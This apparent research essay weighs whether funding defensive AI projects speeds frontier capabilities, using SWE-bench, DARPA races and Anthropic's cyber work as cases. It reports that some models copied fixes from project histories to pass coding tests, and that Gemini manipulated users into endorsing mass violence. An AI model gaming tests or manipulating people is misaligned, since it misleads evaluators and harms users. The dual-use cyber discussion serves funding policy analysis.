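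OpenAI adopted SWE-bench in August 2024, partly for safety reasons. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, covers a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, which made models look less capable than they were. So OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 tasks and published a cleaned set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

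A few months later, Anthropic announced that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49 per cent on the cleaned set, SWE-bench Verified, beating the previous best of 45 per cent. Anthropic said the benchmark was popular because it used real engineering tasks, left room for improvement, and tested a whole agent (a model together with the software that lets it use tools). Labs soon routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new frontier models.

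| Date | System | Version of the benchmark | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Devin | Original, 570 tasks | 13.86% | Cognition |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Verified | 49% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
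| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% | R&D World |

Labs now notice good new benchmarks much faster than they did in 2023, although each one also has many more competitors. In 2026 Yang helped release ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild an entire program from scratch. Every frontier model scored zero at launch, and GPT-5.5 solved its first task about a week later. Snorkel AI says benchmark builders make tools that frontier labs "hill-climb on", and has committed $3 million to funding such tools.

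### Better scores without better models

Part of the rise in SWE-bench scores from 2 to 95 per cent came from changes to the benchmark and to the software around the models, so the rise does not measure how much research SWE-bench redirected. OpenAI found that GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the cleaned one. On an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored between 2.7 and 28.3 per cent depending on the software around it, much of which outside developers had written.

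Models can also learn benchmark answers by accident, because labs train them on public code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and judged 59.4 per cent of them flawed. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the problem report never mentioned.

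That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. But R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, so the model must have passed roughly 60 of them. It may have seen the answers in training, or it may be very good at guessing what a project's developers wanted, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

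Passing the tests is also easier than writing code that a project would accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automatic tests with software maintainers' judgement, and warns that taking scores at face value can exaggerate how useful agents are. A lab that trained only for the score could therefore spend a lot of money on a model that is less useful as a programmer than its score suggests.

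OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor by different researchers. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

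The clearest documented spending that SWE-bench caused at a frontier lab was on auditing the benchmark. Across its three audits, OpenAI paid for software engineers to do at least 7,300 reviews of individual tasks. If each review cost $100, which is a guess, the total was about $700,000, far less than $19 million.

OpenAI has provided some direct evidence of a wider influence. In explaining its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it warned that flawed evaluations can end up "affecting research priorities". A lab would hardly worry about this if benchmark scores didn't affect what its researchers did. But OpenAI gave no example, so its warning supports the idea that benchmarks influence research without showing how much money they redirect.

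### Would labs have worked on coding anyway?

Frontier labs would almost certainly have worked on programming without SWE-bench, the coding benchmark from Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton, although perhaps not in quite the same way. The SWE-bench paper begins by noting that companies were already putting language models into coding assistants, and OpenAI had published its own programming benchmark, HumanEval, two years earlier. Programmers are also unusually good customers for AI, because they can check its work and their time is expensive.

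Other researchers had similar ideas. Yang mentions CommitZero, a benchmark from around the same time in which a model had to rewrite the working code that had been removed from a software library. Without SWE-bench, labs would probably have adopted another realistic coding test within months.

SWE-bench may have influenced how labs trained their models to code more than whether they did so. Its tasks come with automatic checks, so similar tasks can be used for reinforcement learning. Jimenez and colleagues also released 19,000 similar tasks from 37 other projects for training. Frontier labs could easily have made their own, but the researchers had shown how to turn ordinary software projects into training tasks with very few resources.

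Labs have since spent heavily on exercises of this kind. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Epoch AI traces the trend to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, so it would be wrong to credit SWE-bench with that sum.

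Even a modest estimate of SWE-bench's influence is large compared with its cost. If it led labs to start $200 million a year of coding research one month earlier, it brought forward about $17 million in spending. The labs would have spent that money on coding a month later anyway, so the lasting effect is a one-month head start on one skill.

Labs have moved on from SWE-bench. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omits it and lists two newer coding tests, FrontierCode and FrontierSWE. Cognition, which used SWE-bench to introduce Devin, created FrontierCode. A company with a product to sell now does some of the work a university group did in 2023. This makes it harder to argue that labs would have lacked a target without outside grants.

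### DARPA's driverless-car races

DARPA's driverless-car competitions are a better case for small prizes, because far fewer companies were working on the technology. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert fastest. The best entry got a little over seven miles. A year later DARPA offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished a similar course, with Stanford University's in first place. In 2007 DARPA moved the competition to streets with traffic and paid three winners a total of $3.5 million, with Carnegie Mellon University in first place.

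DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes for its driverless-car competitions, although it also helped fund some of the teams and paid to run the events. In 2009 Google started its own driverless-car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired other engineers from the competitions. Court documents later showed that Google had spent about $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, about 200 times the prize money. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis.

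DARPA's driverless-car races brought engineers together, gave them a common problem, and showed in public that it could be solved. Google then hired people who had already worked on it for years. This is a stronger link between a project and a company's later work than a benchmark score in a launch announcement. The field existed before the races, since a Carnegie Mellon vehicle had steered itself most of the way across the United States in 1995. Some company would probably have tried to build a driverless car eventually, but nobody can say how many years later the investment would have come without DARPA.

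A sponsor can also attract a great deal of money to a technology without controlling how it is spent. DARPA was interested in military vehicles, and Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but Google's investment went into civilian cars.

### Anthropic's training for cyber defence

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that the company assigned a small research team to improve the defensive skills of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team worked on making the model better at finding and repairing flaws in code and at testing simulated networks for weaknesses. It avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware or developing advanced ways to exploit a flaw.

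Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on two outside benchmarks. One of them, Cybench, consists of challenges from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, the model solved 76.5 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for a model Anthropic had released about seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 also solved more challenges with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, a larger and more expensive model, did with ten.

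In the other benchmark, CyberGym, a model reads a description of a known flaw in real open-source software and tries to reproduce it. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9 per cent of the flaws with a spending limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7 per cent with 30 attempts at each, costing about $45. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5 per cent of the programs on a single attempt and in more than a third with 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 found them in about 2 per cent on a single attempt.

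Repair was harder. Anthropic had Claude compare the model's repairs with those written by human developers, and Claude judged 15 per cent equivalent. The true success rate could be higher, because a flaw often has more than one correct fix.

It is hard to tell how much the small team contributed. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with older models, which differed in many other ways, rather than with a copy trained without the defensive work. The company also wrote that Claude's earlier hacking skills were by-products of general improvement, so some of the gain would have come anyway.

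The results also show that it is difficult to improve defence alone. Both benchmarks test skills that an attacker can use, since reproducing a flaw is often the first step towards exploiting it. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's hacking challenges included finding and exploiting weaknesses in web applications. The scores rose even though the team had avoided clearly offensive training.

### Did outside defensive projects influence the labs?

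Anthropic gave several reasons for starting the work. Its own tests had shown rapid progress in cyber skills over the previous year. It had caught a criminal using Claude to run a large extortion scheme, and had found Claude being used in espionage against telecommunications companies. Other frontier labs were using models to find new flaws. Anthropic also cited DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams had used Claude among other models.

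Anthropic's mention of the competition is the closest thing to a documented case of an outside defensive project influencing a frontier lab's training, but the timing makes it weak evidence. The final took place less than two months before Anthropic published its results, too late to have prompted much of the work on Sonnet 4.5. The semi-final a year earlier, or the teams' use of Claude during the competition, could have had more effect. Anthropic cited the competition as evidence that AI had become useful for security, but didn't claim that it would have acted differently without it.

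Anthropic used Cybench and CyberGym to judge whether its model had improved, and had tracked Cybench for more than a year. It valued outside tests because they helped show that it wasn't just training its model to do well on its own tests, and it asked for more evaluations, particularly of defensive skills. A funder who paid for a good defensive evaluation would have some reason to expect a frontier lab to use it.

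However, a lab can use a benchmark without spending more on defence, and Anthropic hasn't said that either benchmark led it to spend more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published anything that credits an outside defensive project with changing how they train models.

The evidence on later cyber work is weaker still. In June 2026 Anthropic described its Mythos models as excelling at both finding and exploiting flaws. Its list of results for Claude Fable 5.2 includes two cybersecurity tests alongside the coding tests. Labs now compete openly on these skills and run their own programmes for defenders, such as Daybreak and Glasswing, so they have plenty of reasons to continue without encouragement from a $1 million project.

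On the available evidence, outside projects plausibly influence what frontier labs work on, but only slightly. Influencing the labs' plans was probably easier in 2023 or 2024, when cyber defence was a smaller part of their work. It may also be easier today in areas that the labs still neglect.

### A consistency test for funders

Some funders hope that a demonstration will persuade frontier labs to do more for defence. A funder who counts on this cannot also assume that the project is too small to redirect labs towards capability work, because both effects depend on the same people at the labs paying attention.

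Let *p* be the chance that labs respond and *M* the money they would then move. Of that money, let *d* be the share that goes to defence and *c* the share that goes to general or offensive capability. Then:

expected money moved to defence = *p* × *M* × *d*

expected money moved to capability = *p* × *M* × *c*

Dividing the money moved to defence by the money moved to capability gives *d*/*c*. The chance of a response and the amount of money both cancel, so the project's size does not affect the balance. With the earlier average of $475,000, a project for which *d* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.3 would move about $330,000 to defence and $140,000 to capability. Lowering *p* reduces the side effect and the hoped-for benefit by the same proportion.

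Forethought suggests that demonstrating the value of a useful application can change the incentives around it. This is compatible with its view that peripheral applications would barely affect AI timelines, because that view depends on the kind of application. A funder therefore can't conclude that a project would barely affect timelines just because the grant is small.

There are reasons to think *d* is much larger than *c* for a particular project. Labs may already be doing all the coding research they can, while nobody there has considered repairing the software in water-treatment plants. They would then learn little about coding from a demonstration, but a lot about water-treatment plants. A test can also reward the defensive part of a task, such as repairing flaws. If it gives points only for finding flaws, a lab that wants a high score has no reason to work on repairs.

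Commercial incentives often draw labs away from defensive work. A lab can sell a better coding agent to millions of programmers, but a small utility may be unable to pay for a repair tool. A lab that sees an impressive demonstration of automatic repair may therefore copy the general technique without making a tool for utilities. DARPA's races had a similar result. Far more money than the agency spent went to a use it had not intended.

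A project can avoid much of this problem by trying to influence someone other than the frontier labs. Forethought hopes to shift incentives across the whole market, including security companies, insurers and government buyers. If a demonstration persuades a health ministry to buy repair software for its hospitals, defence improves whether or not any frontier lab notices. The funder can then assume a low *p* for the labs without giving up the main benefit.

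## How should a funder judge a particular project?

A defensive project is worth funding only if the good from earlier protection outweighs the harm from earlier capability. Forethought proposes this comparison for applications that might speed up AI, and expects that some will be worth accelerating however much a funder dislikes faster AI progress. It doesn't attach numbers. One way to do so is to count both sides in days, with weights, because a day is not worth the same everywhere. If frontier AI arrives a day early, every protection that anyone is working on loses a day. If attackers get one tool a day early, only the people exposed to that kind of attack lose anything. A project passes if:

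days of earlier protection > *W* × days the frontier moves + *V* × days attackers gain

*W* is the number of days of this protection the funder would give up to prevent one day of frontier progress. In the earlier example of a thousand equally valuable protections, *W* is 1,000. *V* is the number of days the funder would give up to prevent one day of progress by attackers in the project's own field. It is about 1 where attack and defence are evenly matched.

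In biology, *V* should be higher. Moulange cites a RAND study that found five broad asymmetries between biological attackers and defenders, four of which favour attackers. For example, a pathogen spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. So a tool that helps both sides equally leaves defenders worse off.

### Four estimates of the cost

A funder needs four estimates to judge a project's downsides. Two of them, the budget-share formula and the chance of finding a general technique, measure the same progress at the frontier, so a cautious funder uses the larger. The other two are how much a release would help attackers and the chance that a frontier lab changes its plans.

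| Estimate | Typical size for a $1 million grant | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Budget share | Up to 28 minutes at the frontier | Could easily be 20 times lower, but is unlikely to be much higher for ordinary work |
| General technique | About 17 minutes for a project that tests a new training method, and close to zero for most others | The chance of success alone could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more in either direction |
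| Release to attackers | Anything from nothing to a couple of months in one field | Depends on what attackers already have and whether they would use the release |
| Redirected lab | A day or two of progress in one skill | Mostly guesswork, and larger for benchmarks and prizes |

For a project that publishes something attackers could use, the release usually matters most. Even with *W* at 1,000, the 17 minutes for a general technique equal 12 days of protection, while a good attack tool might put criminals two months ahead. The technique estimate can be larger than the release estimate when the project's main product is a new way of training models. The budget share, the only estimate the budget-share argument considers, rarely determines the result.

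In an interview quoted by Moulange, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a former director of the US intelligence agencies' research programme, asks two questions that help with the release estimate. How long would a major rival country need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with resources like Al Qaeda's in the 2000s need? If the country would take a month with or without the project, but the project would cut the group's time from five years to one, nearly all of the project's harm would come from the group.

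At least one real case supports the redirection estimate. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence, but would manipulate users into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A small outside project therefore changed a frontier lab's work in the direction the project's funders would want. But FAR.AI had found an embarrassing fault in Google's own product, which is probably more persuasive than a good idea or a low score.

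Funders can't look up most of these numbers. In a paper on research into AI and cyber risk, the Paris Peace Forum and the French AI safety centre CeSIA (2026) write of lifting "the fog in which today's investments are made". Rough guesses are still useful if changing them doesn't change the verdict.

### Three grants of $1 million

The three projects below are hypothetical, and their probabilities are guesses. In all three, frontier spending is OpenAI's $19 billion a year, λ = *q* = 1, *W* = 1,000 and *V* = 1.

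**An outbreak-detection service** pays for access to an existing model, which reads hospital and wastewater reports and alerts health agencies to unusual patterns. It would start working six months before anything similar, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the agencies act on its alerts, so the expected benefit is 90 days of protection. Hardly any of the work is relevant to general capability (φ = 0.01), so it advances the frontier by about 17 seconds, which is equivalent to losing 0.2 days of protection. An attacker might also learn how to avoid detection, and a 1 per cent chance of a 30-day advantage adds 0.3 days to the loss. The project is unlikely to change any frontier lab's plans.

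The project passes easily whatever the value of φ. Even if all of its work were relevant to general capability, the downside would rise only from 0.5 days to about 19.5, still far below 90. The project would fail only if *W* reached about 470,000.

**A software-repair agent.** The project trains a model to find and repair flaws in the software that small utilities use, then publishes the agent, training method and training data. Utilities would get such a tool 90 days sooner, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they install it, so the expected benefit is 45 days. The release would also advance attackers' ability to find flaws by 60 days. Attackers are better than small utilities at getting unfamiliar software to work, so there is a 75 per cent chance that they use it, and the expected harm is also 45 days.

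Half of the work goes into the training method (φ = 0.5), which gives a budget-share cost of 9.6 days. The project also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a method that puts the frontier a month ahead. Assuming others would otherwise find that method two years later, this chance gives a cost of 12 days, and the funder uses this larger figure. There is also a 2.5 per cent chance that a lab redirects $19 million, which would bring the skill of handling flaws forward by ten weeks. With 70 per cent of the expected speed-up going to defence, this adds about 1.2 days to the benefit and 0.5 days to the cost.

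The project fails because its cost, 57.5 days, exceeds its benefit, 46.2 days. The chance of finding a general method is the least certain number, but varying it doesn't change the result. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the budget share becomes the larger estimate and the total cost is still 55 days. If it is 1 in 100, the cost is about 165 days. Even if a funder didn't care about the frontier at all and set *W* to zero, the benefit and the cost would be almost equal.

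**A public benchmark of cyber skill.** The project publishes several hundred tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws. This protects nobody directly, but suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that the results persuade companies or governments to protect their systems 60 days sooner. The expected benefit is nine days. The budget share (φ = 0.05) subtracts one day, and a small chance that the tasks teach attackers something subtracts another half a day. The largest loss comes from labs training their models to score well on the benchmark. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this redirects $19 million to a skill on which labs spend $100 million a year, attackers gain 6.9 days on average.

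Nine days against 8.4 is too close to call, and the result depends on what earns points on the benchmark. If half the points were for repairing flaws, half of the redirected work would help defenders, and the project would pass, with 12.5 days against 4.9.

| Days of protection, or the equivalent | Outbreak detection | Software repair | Cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 90 | 46.2 | 9 |
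| Cost: frontier moves | 0.2 | 12 | 1 |
| Cost: release to attackers | 0.3 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Cost: redirected lab | 0 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Total cost | 0.5 | 57.5 | 8.4 |
| Verdict | Passes | Fails | Too close to call |
| One assumption changed | All work relevant to general capability | Discovery ten times less likely | Half the points for repair |
| New verdict | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Each grant has the same share of frontier spending, so the budget-share argument would approve all three.

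A project that passes probably does more good than harm, but a funder may still have better uses for the money. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for biosecurity, which closed in May 2026, puts detection by genetic sequencing outside its core priorities and says the organization is much less likely to fund such work.

### What funders say they require

Few published funding calls from 2025 and 2026 set a condition on capability side effects. The clearest condition is in a 2026 call on the safety of AI agents that interact with one another. The call offers grants of up to $1 million, and its five funders include Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable "in the absence of a clear safety motivation". A project that mainly produces a better-performing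 system and treats safety as an afterthought is "out of scope regardless of framing".

That wording should stop some applicants from presenting capability work as safety work, which Ren and colleagues warned about. But it concerns only a project's main purpose, so a sincere safety project with a large side effect would still qualify.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the same call asks whether a market failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) similarly sought proposals that went further than "commercial researchers are already incentivized to do" in one of its 21 research areas, on training models to do more of their reasoning in words. These conditions favour projects whose benefits and side effects would both otherwise arrive late, because a lab that has no reason to look for a method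 will take longer to find it.

Conditions on dual use, meaning work that could serve both attack and defence, are a little more common. The most detailed are in the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, which had a limit of $600,000. Applicants had to provide "a clear protocol for identifying and managing security-sensitive findings", including unexpected ones. They had to make their results open by default, but could justify limiting access if openness posed a risk of harm.

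OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme had funded 28 projects from more than a thousand applications by March 2025 (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). In its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, OpenAI rules out offensive-security projects, expects every project to aim for "maximal public benefit and sharing", and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for this. The repair-agent project in the example would meet both conditions, since it is defensive and publishes everything, but publishing everything is why it fails the test.

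The form also bears on the chance that a project will redirect a lab. It invites applicants to show where current models fall short in security, and requires them to acknowledge that OpenAI may develop similar or identical projects itself. Applicants to this programme can therefore assume that a frontier lab will at least notice their idea.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that restrictions on publication will depend on the project and the source of its money. The institute also accepts projects that investigate new threats. The five criteria in its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and whether the team can deliver. None mentions dual use or capability side effects, though each partner in the fund may apply its own criteria.

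Coefficient Giving's biosecurity call also states no condition on dual use or publication, although the funder expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. An earlier Open Philanthropy call on AI governance named "project risks" among its criteria, according to a summary of *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*. A funder may well ask privately about the risks of dual use and publication once it is considering a grant, but applicants can't design a project around a condition they haven't seen.

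Some published criteria favour the features that raise the cost side:

- Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants*, from an AI company, prefers methods that are easy to implement, reproduce and apply in different settings. Those are good qualities in research, and they also make a method easy for a frontier lab to adopt.
- *Foresight Institute AI safety RFPs* seeks open-source agents that automate parts of scientific research and can adapt to different fields. Automating research is Forethought's own example of an application that might shorten AI timelines.
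- The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* asks for benchmarks of how well models identify and exploit new flaws.
- Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations makes difficulty a requirement for new benchmarks. A hard benchmark stays informative for longer, but it also gives labs a target for longer.

None of this makes the projects mistakes. Governments need to know what models can do, and an exploitation benchmark may be the best way to find out. But a funder who adopts these criteria has to estimate the side effects separately.

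### What a project can hold back

A funder can often improve a project that fails by changing what it publishes. For the repair agent, withholding the part that searches for flaws helps more than withholding the general training method, which is the obvious candidate because a frontier lab might adopt it. Withholding the method and the data removes 12 days of harm, which only makes the project's harm equal to its benefit. Suppose that withholding the part that searches for flaws cuts the attackers' gain by nine-tenths but makes the agent less convenient, so that the chance of utilities installing it falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

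| What the project publishes | Benefit in days | Cost in days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 46.2 | 57.5 | Fails |
| Everything except the training method and data | 46.2 | 45.5 | About even |
| Everything except the flaw finder | 37.2 | 17 | Passes |
| Only the repair tool | 37.2 | 5 | Passes |

The third row assumes that attackers can't use the published method and data to rebuild the flaw finder. If they can, the project has to hold back both.

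Leaving things out makes the work harder to check. Other researchers need the training method to reproduce a result, and they need the training data to see whether it contained the answers to the tests. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call shows the conflict, because it also required applicants to explain how the wider scientific community would validate their findings. A project can reduce this problem by letting a few outside researchers examine the full work in confidence, but they will find fewer mistakes than the public would.

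Sometimes researchers can leave out the dangerous part before they start. Open Philanthropy once sought estimates of the risk of a global biological catastrophe, and wanted them made without creating information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread. It suggested treating the biological details of a threat as a "black box". This works for estimating how likely something is, but a repair tool has to deal with the details of real flaws.

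**Review before publication.** Somebody outside the project can read the results first and decide what to release. No funder seems to have published figures on how long this takes or how often it changes a decision. The main drawback is probably that defenders have to wait for the results along with everyone else. Researchers who need publications for their careers may also turn down a grant if they won't learn what they can publish until the work is done, so a funder who wants review should put the rules in the grant agreement.

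A security specialist can usually tell whether a program helps people break into computers, but recognising an important training method is much harder, as the researchers who first tested multi-query attention discovered. A default rule against publishing training methods that defenders don't need may therefore work better than asking reviewers to pick out the important ones.

**Staged release.** A project can give its tool to trusted defenders first and publish it later. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes a few cases where releasing a risky defensive tool may still be worthwhile, including a secure service for users the developer knows and trusts. Early release to defenders can also improve the tool. Moulange complains that developers often publish a tool without checking whether defenders want it or can fit it into their work, and recommends giving them prototypes early and measuring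 how much the tool helps, ideally in randomised trials. A developer who does this may persuade more defenders to use the tool than one who only posts the code online.

But somebody has to decide whom to trust, and a volunteer who maintains an important program from home may be left out because they are harder to verify than a hospital or national laboratory. Running a secure service also costs money every month, which a $1 million project may not have after the grant ends. The first stage is useful only while attackers lack something as good. Open models are six or seven months behind closed ones on cyber skills, so a tool that only matches today's best closed model loses most of its reason for secrecy in about that time. A funder can set a date for reconsidering the restriction so that it doesn't continue out of habit.

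### How much review is worth the trouble?

Some people would say that reviewing projects for side effects on capabilities is a waste of effort, because those effects are negligible for nearly every project. The outbreak-detection service supports this view, since a two-week delay for review would lose an expected seven days of protection, 14 times the total harm that the review could prevent. Review also costs money. A specialist's fee of $10,000 would be 1 per cent of a $1 million grant but 20 per cent of a $50,000 grant, the bottom of the usual range in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy expected to decide on small grants after reading the applicant's plans and holding a short video call, and a long investigation of side effects would make that quick decision impossible.

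Refusing a project may not prevent its side effects, either. Forethought points out that when one investor or developer gives up on an innovation, others may step in. The refusal then only delays the work, and the next funder may set no conditions. If conditions on publication would solve the problem, a funder therefore has good reason to prefer a grant with those conditions over a refusal.

The opposite complaint is that funders give too little attention to rare, large harms, which they seldom see in their own experience. Funders also like long shots. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) encourages "speculative, high-risk projects" that could bring significant change if they succeed. This is sensible for philanthropy, since a few successes can make up for many failures. But a project with a small chance of a very large benefit may also have a small chance of a very large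 harm, and a funder who counts the benefit should also count the harm. Moulange warns more strongly that building powerful tools that help both attackers and defenders, without safeguards, "flirts with catastrophe" in a field that already favours attackers.

The sceptics are right about most projects, and the worriers are right about a few. A two-week review of the repair agent would also cost about seven days of protection, but it could turn a project that fails by 11 days into one that passes by 32. The funder's problem is to find those projects cheaply, and an application form could do much of it with three questions:

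1. Will the project develop a new way of training or running AI models?
2. Will it publish anything that would help an attacker who already has the best open model?
3. Does it hope that frontier labs will train on its results or copy its approach?

An applicant who can truthfully answer no to all three questions needs no further review. Most projects that apply an existing model to a defensive problem should qualify, provided they don't publish a new attack tool. If any answer is yes, somebody should make the relevant estimate before the project is funded, though the project isn't necessarily harmful. Applicants have a reason to answer no, so the person checking the form should know enough about AI to notice when "fine-tuning for our use case" is really a new training method.
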